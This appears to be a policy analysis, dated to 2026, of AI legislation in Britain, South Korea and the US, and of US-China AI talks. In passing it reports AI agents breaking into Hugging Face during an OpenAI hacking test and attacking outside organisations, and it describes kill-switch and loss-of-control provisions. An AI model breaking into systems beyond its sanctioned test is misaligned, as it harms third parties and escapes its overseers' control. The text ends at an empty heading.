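Donald Trump's election in the United States helped delay AI law in Britain. The Labour government first planned a narrow bill that would have required companies to submit their models to Britain's AI safety institute for testing. Ministers postponed it to stay in line with the new Trump administration because they did not want to discourage investment, the Romanian outlet Mediafax reported in *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, then decided on a broader bill,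 which tied a fairly popular safety measure to a much harder dispute between musicians and AI companies over copyright.

Kyle left the post in September 2025 without publishing even a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. His successor, Liz Kendall, held it for ten months. LabourList blamed the delay on competing priorities. With no election due until 2029, the government could always postpone the bill to another session.

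The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills, but Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted that none was a dedicated AI bill. Many Labour MPs were then trying to force out Prime Minister Keir Starmer, and The Week's *What's in the King's Speech?* (2026) warned that a new leader might want a very different programme. Starmer announced his resignation the next month. Andy Burnham replaced him on 20 July and became the seventh prime minister since 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andy Burnham becomes the U.K.'s seventh prime minister in a decade* (2026).

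Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that week that countries had a "narrow window" in which to shape AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argued that Britain's success would depend largely on Burnham's choices in his first few months. But Burnham had already abolished the technology department and dismissed Kendall (Privacy Laws & Business, *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*, 2026). He promoted Narayan to attend cabinet and moved the AI Security Institute into a new department at the centre of government, while the business department took over frontier technologies. Howse and Figueiredo expected the change to slow policymaking (*What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?*, 2026). One consultant had given up on getting any work done before September or October (Ball, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, 2026).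 Burnham's officials therefore spent much of his first few months working out who was responsible for what.

Ministers also doubted whether they needed a law. In August, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation*, Narayan said he would consider regulation if it became the better way to protect the public. He stressed that only Britain and the United States could examine frontier models before release, and Britain had this access through voluntary agreements. In late September he told a Labour Party conference event that building superintelligence in Britain was already impossible in practice, partly because of copyright law, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains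 on unlicensed material, but that is different from a ban.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had meanwhile introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence. It was due for debate on 13 November, but according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to make much progress because bills from individual MPs rarely pass without the government's support.

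After AI agents attacked several outside organisations, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, said the announcement set no timetable and placed no obligation on AI developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). In late November, attackers apparently aided by AI tools then disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits.

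The attack drew attention to AI, and Burnham responded quickly. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point, and he announced a cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed a largely peripheral issue for him when he took office. His government promised to pass a cybersecurity bill, already before Parliament, that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. However, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions no bill on frontier developers.

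Burnham's main goal is an international "Manchester Compact" at a G20 summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Like Sunak, he has chosen a summit, which gives him a fixed date without requiring a domestic law. The government could still introduce a frontier AI bill at any time, but a bill that has not passed when the parliamentary session ends fails unless MPs agree to carry it over, as Full Fact's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) explains.

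### South Korea passes a law during an impeachment

South Korea's first attempt at a general AI law ended with an election. A subcommittee of the National Assembly approved a bill in February 2023, but it went no further and lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Members of the new Assembly introduced their own proposals. The science committee merged 19 of them and approved the result on 26 November 2024.

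A week later, on 3 December, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law. The Assembly forced him to lift it within hours and impeached him on 14 December, which suspended him from office. On 26 December it passed the AI Basic Act, with 260 of the 264 members present voting in favour. The next day it impeached the acting president. The next acting president vetoed several bills that the opposition wanted but let the AI act become law in January 2025.

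The committee had settled the bill's text before the crisis began, and both main parties supported it. The dates therefore don't support the conclusion that the disorder opened a policy window. The case does show that a bill with broad support and a finished text can survive extreme political conflict.

The act took effect on 22 January 2026, under a different president, Lee Jae-myung. It requires labels on AI-generated content and puts duties on "high-impact" uses. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks, but the government set the threshold for these models at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would not impose any fines for at least a year. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Kraus cites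 commentators who found the Korean law "far more innovation-friendly" than the European one. The Korean law was meant largely to promote the industry, so it would have been lenient even without the crisis.

### Did deadlines produce law or weaken it?

The EU's election deadline probably pushed negotiators to settle a dispute they had failed to settle in November 2023, but it probably also made the threat from France, Germany and Italy more dangerous, because the Parliament had no time to wait for them to change their minds. Even so, delay would probably have hurt the Parliament's side more than the deadline did. Parties on the right gained seats in June 2024, Trump won in November 2024, and by 2025 several European leaders wanted fewer rules. The negotiators couldn't have known all of this in December 2023, but they did know that the next Parliament might be less favourable.

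The June 2024 deadline also applied only to the vote, not to the technical standards. The standards were late, and that was the Commission's main reason for the Omnibus. American negotiators who rush to pass an AI law before January 2029 could have the same problem if the law depends on testing standards that don't exist yet.

Britain's government had a five-year term, a large majority and a manifesto promise, but more than two years into the term it still had no AI bill. This is consistent with the idea that governments delay when they have no deadline, although ministers also had other reasons to hesitate once Trump took office. South Korea had no election approaching either, but it passed its AI law within seven months of the new Assembly's first day. Its parties already agreed on what the law should contain, whereas British ministers had still not decided whether they wanted one.

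## What can Washington still decide before January 2029?

Members of Congress had written plenty of AI bills, but after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, neither party could pass one alone. This put the United States in almost the opposite position to Britain.

### What the voters asked for

By 4 December Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats and Republicans 173 (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Some November reports give the Democrats 258 or 259 because recounts were still going on. Runoffs on 12 December will settle the last two seats, both in Louisiana, where Republicans are the favourites (CNA, *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*). Democrats will also hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

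AI had some influence on the result, but it is hard to say which worries about AI mattered. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the poll as covering AI and data centres together. If so, we can't tell from it whether a voter feared losing control of AI or a higher electricity bill.

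Other results point mostly to local and economic complaints. In the NBC poll, 76 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres and sided against the industry in all but one. It also quotes an investment analyst who thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. But Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher among voters' concerns.

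Polls on AI itself show wide support for regulation, though they don't show that safety decided anyone's vote. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that in September, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". The National Law Review cites an October survey in which 66 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation.

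Lawmakers' first plans after the election also prioritised the cost of living. *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Democrats intend to spend their first 100 days on Medicaid, health insurance tax credits and investigations of the administration. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan energy permitting bill that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The election therefore gave Democrats a strong reason to act on data centres. The public supports action on AI safety, but Democrats have little evidence that voters would punish them for doing nothing.

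### Chip controls in the lame-duck session

The AI measures most likely to pass before January concern exports to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and committee chairs have agreed to put three bills into the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require that advanced chips sent abroad be trackable. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines, including those from Dutch and Japanese companies.

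In 2025 Nvidia, with help from the White House, got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. The new bills had also stalled for more than a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). Then, on 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with a woman whom American intelligence officials considered a Chinese asset. Her former company, a major Nvidia customer, had already been accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Huang resigned on 12 November but returned 11 days later, after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to take him back. On 1 December he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Two days later the Republican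 senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval the bills needed, agreed to include them.

Both chambers must still pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century, and Trump must sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that Trump will have to accept almost anything in the bill because he wants its money for defence and the Iran war (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)). He is probably right, although Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him. Republican leaders also have a reason to settle the terms now, because Democrats will control both chambers when Congress writes the next bill.

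On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described a permanent ban, but a few days later Eastland reported an 18-month one. If the 18 months begin when Trump signs the bill in December 2026, the ban could end in June 2028, seven months before he leaves office, and he might then be able to allow the sales again.

Critics also doubt the controls will work. Hindustan Times argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's efforts to build its own chipmaking machines. Even if the three bills succeed in limiting what Chinese companies can train, they would not require any American developer to test a model or report an accident.

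### Did the summer's hacks open a policy window?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. It called the incident "unprecedented". A few days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI "kill switch" bill, which POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) connects to the disclosure. On 6 August Lieu said that Congress had to pass the bill that year because the hacks were continuing (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In November House members from both parties started an AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate quickly when AI systems malfunction.

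The hacks therefore gave AI safety more attention, but by early December Congress hadn't passed a safety law in response. The main proposals already existed in draft before the hack was public. The text of the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, and Obernolte and Trahan, the sponsors of the other main House bill, published an early draft of it in June.

Congress moved much faster after the Nvidia scandal, with only five weeks between the first report and Scott's approval, partly because the chip bills were further along. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a House committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. The defence bill was also a few weeks from completion. The safety bills had only just reached their committees in late July, shortly before members left to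 campaign. The scandal also discredited the chip bills' most effective opponent, whereas the hacks left Trump's objections to binding safety rules in place. In the terms of Herweg and colleagues, the hacks opened an agenda window, while the scandal opened a decision window.

This suggests that another AI incident would matter most if it happened when a safety bill was already written and Congress was about to complete a must-pass bill. Advocates can prepare the safety bill in advance, since they can't choose when an incident happens.

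### The safety bills waiting for the new Congress

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, from Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. All of them would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control.

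Larger developers, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would have to give a licensed outside organisation access to their unredacted records at any time. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

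The outside organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard leaves a lot of room for disagreement, because a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could argue that the cures justify a considerable danger.

The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down, and to report a serious incident within 15 days. Both bills would let a cabinet secretary order a company to restrict or stop a model.

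| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can give the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that used over $100 million of computing power, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them |
| When | A present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | After an incident, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, or a loss of control |
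| How long the order lasts | 45 days at first, then 90 days, renewable | No limit in the bill |
| How the company can appeal | A hearing where the secretary must justify the order, then federal court | A request to the same secretary, who has five days to answer, then federal court |
| Highest fine for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The Kill Switch Act's emergency power might not have covered the Hugging Face hack. The bill's definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI was testing the agents when they broke in. Officials could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents had reached another company's systems, but clearer wording in the bill would avoid the dispute.

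Other proposals are less complete. Senator Cantwell's six-principle framework calls for reports on loss of control, dangerous hacking abilities and unsafe "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design more capable ones. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer when its AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. It wouldn't depend on Trump's agencies for enforcement, but it would mostly work after the harm has happened.

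Anthropic has also given lawmakers a draft. It defines a catastrophic risk with almost the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act, and it would preempt state laws only on the issues it regulates, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, banning superintelligence and pausing the development of advanced AI until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it.

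Trahan's attempt to improve the FRONTIER Act shows how difficult a compromise could be. The June draft angered many Democrats because it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let states enforce stricter laws. By 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Even if the revision wins over Democrats, Trahan will also need Republican support.

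### How many Republicans a bill needs

The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats support the bill. Each Democrat who votes against it adds one to the number of Republicans needed in the last three rows.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 173 to 175 |
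| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

A veto override is harder in the Senate, where Democrats need a quarter of the Republicans, than in the House, where they need about a sixth. Senators have reached two-thirds on AI before, when they voted against the moratorium on state enforcement, and the energy bill got 73 votes in November. But Trump had not vetoed either measure, and a Republican senator might vote for an AI bill and still refuse to override his veto of it.

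A moderate bill seems able to win the votes of four Republican senators. Josh Hawley, for example, has joined the Democrat Chris Murphy in proposing to let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Finding eleven Republican senators to override a Trump veto would be much harder, so most AI bills that pass will need his signature.

### The first year of the new Congress

National Law Review expects Democratic committee chairs to begin early in 2027 with hearings and demands for documents on safety incidents and model testing. These can uncover facts needed for a later bill, but they can't make a company change how it tests a model.

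Democrats haven't decided which committees should write the bills. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work on AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint panel with the House, while existing committees continued with the most urgent bills. Some of the incoming chairs objected because they didn't want to lose control of the subject. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen, and Schumer hadn't said which plan he preferred. A new committee could easily spend several months of 2027 hiring staff and arguing about its powers.

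A separate safety bill can pass in 2027 if it attracts enough Republicans and Trump accepts it. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats match their proposals to the White House's March 2026 framework, which asked Congress to protect children and prevent rises in electricity costs, among other things. Democrats could offer Trump some of these measures in exchange for safety duties, although Daniels warned that they might struggle to satisfy their own voters.

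The next defence bill, which Congress will probably finish in late 2027, is probably the more promising route. Democrats will lead the committees that write it and could add incident reporting or testing standards. Republicans could still block the whole bill in the Senate, or refuse to pass it unless the AI sections are removed. The spending deadline of 1 October 2027 offers a similar chance, with the added risk of a government shutdown.

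The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules. Commerce would have to finish them by about July 2028 to keep them out of the Congressional Review Act's look-back period, so Trump would have to sign the Act by about the start of January 2028, even if Commerce met its deadline. If Commerce took 244 days, its average in O'Connell's study, he would have to sign by the end of October 2027. A defence bill that included the Act and was signed in late December 2027 would leave almost no room for delay.

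Democrats might also hesitate to give Trump's appointees so much authority. A new under secretary, appointed by the commerce secretary, would issue the FRONTIER Act's rules. But the act would let state attorneys general sue over many violations, so a Democratic state could sue if the Justice Department didn't.

### The 2028 campaign

According to National Law Review, attention will quickly turn to the presidential race, and Congress probably won't pass a comprehensive AI law before the election unless there is a major incident. Conconi and colleagues found that senators responded to approaching elections on trade. If they do the same on AI, the campaign could help a safety bill, because voters want more regulation and many industry-backed candidates lost in 2026.

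Republicans may draw different conclusions from that election. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, promoted data centres before announcing a halt to new permits, and still lost. Some may change their position earlier, while others may think changing it gained Abbott nothing. Democrats may not want to help Republicans settle an issue that worked well for Democratic candidates.

Congress will have to fund the government by 1 October 2028 and is likely to finish a defence bill by the end of that year. It can add small measures to either, such as money for NIST or a study of AI incidents. A large safety bill is less likely to pass, since each party can hope for better terms after the election. If members leave the defence bill until the lame-duck session, they will know who the next president is, but Trump will still sign or veto it.

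### What Trump can do alone

In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models, as Mollenkamp reported that month. A company can legally decline, but may not feel free to. The Cato Institute argues that the White House has applied its evaluation framework arbitrarily. It cites the White House's treatment of Anthropic as evidence that the executive branch has little incentive to protect free speech.

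On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It asks companies for internal controls, internal auditors, an external auditor and a board committee. Large companies check their financial accounts in a similar way: staff follow set procedures, internal auditors check the staff, outside accountants check the company's work, and a committee of directors supervises all of it.

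Financial auditors, however, apply detailed public standards, and regulators can punish a company that publishes false accounts. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. A company under pressure from a competitor could drop an inconvenient auditor without breaking any law.

The accord may still make a statute easier to pass. Six companies have accepted the idea of outside auditors, so they would find it awkward to oppose a law requiring such auditors. AP notes that the accord left open future regulation.

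Trump can already issue binding rules on chip exports. On 16 November 2026, less than three weeks after the first reports about Huang, the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires exporters to get a licence for certain shipments to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Trump's officials had used the same discretion to approve nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. Trump could also try using the Defense Production Act on AI developers, as Biden did, as long as Congress keeps the relevant parts of the act in force.

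### Deadlock or narrow laws?

Washington may deadlock because Trump's administration has opposed binding safety mandates, Democrats need Republican votes in the Senate, and the presidential race begins within a year. Democrats also disagree among themselves, with some wanting NIST standards and others wanting the government to license AI companies or charter them as it does banks. National Law Review therefore says that many proposals may fail before the 2028 election, and that bipartisan measures on issues such as chip controls and children's online safety have the best odds.

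The Cato Institute expects the same veto to be more useful, stopping the most aggressive proposals and leaving Congress with a reason to pass narrow laws that address specific harms. It wants clear numerical thresholds for government action, such as those in Anthropic's draft, and wants officials to have to persuade a judge before they shut down a model. Because Cato opposes heavy regulation, it has less reason than safety advocates to mind if the narrow laws turn out to be very weak.

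Cato's prediction fits Howell and colleagues' finding that divided government mainly holds back landmark laws. But the AI proposals now before Congress are broader than Cato would like. Both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would let a secretary act before a court reviews the action. The Kill Switch Act also counts a model's concealment of an "intention" as an incident, and officials and companies could argue for a long time about what that means.

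Congress could remove the emergency powers and keep the reporting duties. Cato would have less to object to, Democrats wouldn't have to trust Trump's appointees with a shutdown order, and the European Union already requires developers to report serious incidents. But the government would then learn about a dangerous model without gaining new power to stop it. As a middle course, Congress could require a judge to rule on an emergency order within hours, which neither bill now does.

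## Can the United States and China reach an AI agreement while Trump and Xi are in office?

An American law on frontier models would not stop Chinese companies from building what it forbids, so many advocates of firm limits on superintelligence want China to accept the same limits. Trump can negotiate with China without asking Congress first. He met Xi Jinping, China's leader, in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December.

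### What Trump and Xi have agreed

In Beijing in May, the two governments created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the year's first two summits, but the governments made their specific arrangements on AI in September.

The Washington summit took place on 24 September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue covers AI in general, which Trump calls "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes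 intelligence sound fake.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. For example, neither government has said whether Washington would have to warn Beijing, or how quickly, if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test.

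Within days Trump played down the idea of working with China. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him telling reporters on 26 September, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." Three days later he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI* reports that he also worried about giving away secrets.

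Some of these remarks were about developing AI jointly, which a safety agreement wouldn't require. Two countries can each promise not to train a certain kind of model and still keep secret how they train their other models. But the worry about secrets also applies to inspections, since an inspector who checks a training run might learn the company's methods. Trump's objections are therefore compatible with a narrow agreement but count heavily against one with inspectors.

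Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel before the September summit, expected the two sides to go further in Shenzhen by exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

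The clearest result came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). However, neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. They also have not explained how anyone would check compliance or decided which operations count as major, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. The incident channel also looked less certain than it had in September. In November, The Straits Times described it as an agreement in principle to explore a way of notifying each other.

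Joe Biden reached a similar understanding with Xi as a lame duck. On 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election, the two leaders affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published this in writing. Bessent's version covers more kinds of military action but has weaker backing. American and Chinese officials also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not hold a second round before Biden left office. The new dialogue could also lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

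Nothing that Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 limits what a company in either country may build.

### Two calendars

Trump has to leave office on 20 January 2029, but Xi has no fixed date for leaving. China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in March 2018, and his more powerful post, general secretary of the Communist Party, never had a formal limit. He began his third five-year term as general secretary in October 2022.

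The Chinese Communist Party holds a congress every five years, and the next is due in 2027, probably in the autumn. Delegates choose a Central Committee of about 200 full members, which then names the general secretary and the rest of the top leadership. Senior politicians settle most of this privately beforehand. Xi is widely expected to stay, and no successor has emerged.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
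| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Florida |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce between the two countries expires |
| Probably autumn 2027 | Chinese Communist Party congress |
| November 2027 | G20 summit in Britain |
| 22 January 2028 | First Democratic presidential primary |
| March 2028 | Xi's current term as state president ends |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election |
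| 20 January 2029 | Trump leaves office |

In the months before a party congress, Chinese officials who hope for promotion have a reason to avoid blame for a controversial concession. They may find it easier to negotiate once the jobs are assigned. Xi met the American president within a month after each of the last two congresses, in 2017 and 2022. If he does so again, the British G20 summit would be a convenient date for an AI agreement. Trump would then have 14 months left in office, and the first Democratic primary would be about two months away.

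Xi is 73 and Trump is 80, so illness could end either man's time in office early.

### What each side gains by waiting

Xi has a reason to deal with Trump now, because the next president may be less friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, calls Trump "Xi's best option" in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The article reports that Chinese officials blame divisions within Trump's administration for the latest chip restrictions and want to keep Trump on their side. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that the Republicans' midterm losses had not changed Trump's basic approach to China.

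Chinese officials mostly want Trump to loosen restrictions on trade and technology. They might accept limits on AI in exchange, but Trump may have little to offer. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, he told Fox News that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would be between late 2028 and late 2029, and he will be out of office for most of that period. If the AI OVERWATCH Act passes with the defence bill, it could also prevent him from using chip sales as a bargaining tool until his last seven months in office, when he will be weak in most other ways. Chinese demand is also uncertain. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the less advanced H200 chips, which they can already buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own.

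China could gain from waiting in other ways. An agreement that froze AI development in both countries would preserve the American lead, which Chinese companies might narrow by 2029. China has refused to join nuclear arms control talks for a similar reason. It might also expect a Democratic president to want an AI agreement more than Trump does. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has already called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and VOA quotes her as saying that this "can't wait until 2027". Xi also can't be sure that Trump's successor would keep his promises, since Trump himself left the Paris Agreement twice.

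Trump's argument for waiting is that the United States is ahead. If the lead is growing, he or a later president could negotiate from a stronger position. If it is shrinking, the United States would do better to settle soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

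If Trump and Xi each expect to be in a stronger position later, neither will offer much now, even though they can't both be right. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who co-wrote *The Ratification Premium*, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts in the same ABC report expected modest steps that could lead to closer cooperation later. An accident that frightened both governments would give them more reason to act than a summit could, because both leaders could then see the harm in waiting.

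### The case for a deal in this term

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after the 1946 proposal, wants Trump and Xi to lead a global treaty that would prevent superintelligence and serious misuse of AI, and spread power and wealth more widely. The coalition's president, Rufo Guerreschi, made the case around the start of 2026 in a fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Guerreschi argues that a treaty without the United States and China would be useless, and that neither Trump nor Xi would join one led by somebody else, so the decision is up to them. Because Xi has repeatedly called for global AI governance, the campaign concentrates on Trump. It hopes to reach him through about a dozen people, including Vice President JD Vance, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Steve Bannon, a conservative broadcaster and former Trump adviser. Its memo of more than 350 pages profiles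 these people and suggests ways to persuade them.

Guerreschi writes that conditions for an American-led treaty may be better in 2025–2027 than at any later time he can foresee. He cites Trump's liking for big deals and low approval ratings, anxiety about AI among some of Trump's advisers, and the four summits planned for 2026. He also appeals to Trump's interest in his legacy, promising him an achievement "worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes".

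The coalition has ten organisations, more than 40 advisers and a volunteer staff. It had received $60,000 in total, enough for eight months at its spending rate of $7,500 a month, and was asking for $150,000 to $400,000 to continue through 2027. Because the campaign has had so little money, its failure to get a treaty so far is almost no evidence about whether a better-funded campaign could succeed, so its argument has to be judged on its premises.

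It is unclear whether Xi wants a treaty. He has often said that humans must control AI, but a leader can say this without accepting any limit, and Trump's officials say much the same about military AI. Xi hasn't publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, and the Baruch Plan and the early test ban talks failed over inspections. Guerreschi treats Trump as the only real obstacle, but there is little evidence for that.

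September 2026 was a fairly good test of whether a few people can change Trump's mind about AI. That month Amodei and Altman both announced that their companies would slow down some of their work. Altman and Musk attended the state dinner for Xi, and two days later Trump compared the fears about AI to a series of "hoaxes". Prominent advocates with access to Trump had not persuaded him. Bessent, whom Guerreschi's appeal does not mention, did better with a much smaller request. He worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, and Trump then agreed to it. His success suggests that an official already responsible for talks with China may have more influence than a famous outsider, at least on modest proposals.

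Trump's record on international deals is mixed. In his first term he replaced the North American trade agreement, and a Democratic House approved the new one by 385 votes to 41 in December 2019, which shows that he can get an international agreement through a divided Congress. But after he signed a trade deal with China in January 2020, China bought far less than it had promised. He also met Kim Jong Un of North Korea three times in 2018 and 2019. They produced a general statement about denuclearisation, but their officials never agreed on what North Korea would give up or how to verify it. An AI treaty would need that kind of detail.

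As a hawk, Trump can more easily persuade voters to accept a Chinese promise. Some well-known conservatives would also support him if he said advanced AI was dangerous. Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

**Do voters want a treaty?** Guerreschi writes that 77 percent of American voters support a strong international AI treaty, but he doesn't give the question they answered. People who support a treaty in general may well oppose one that lets Chinese inspectors into American data centres or eliminates jobs. MyJoyOnline describes a Politico poll from September 2026, which found that two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI could destroy humanity, and that 44 percent of Trump's supporters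 would prefer a pause in AI development if one were possible. That is a large share of his supporters, but the question was about a pause, not an agreement with China. Trump also has no more elections to win, so the appeal to his legacy is probably a better argument than public opinion.

Guerreschi's window is also hard to test because no particular event closes it at the end of 2027. The concrete part of his argument was the four summits, three of which have taken place without a treaty. Neither government has announced that it is drafting one.

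### A plan that leaves the agreement to the next president

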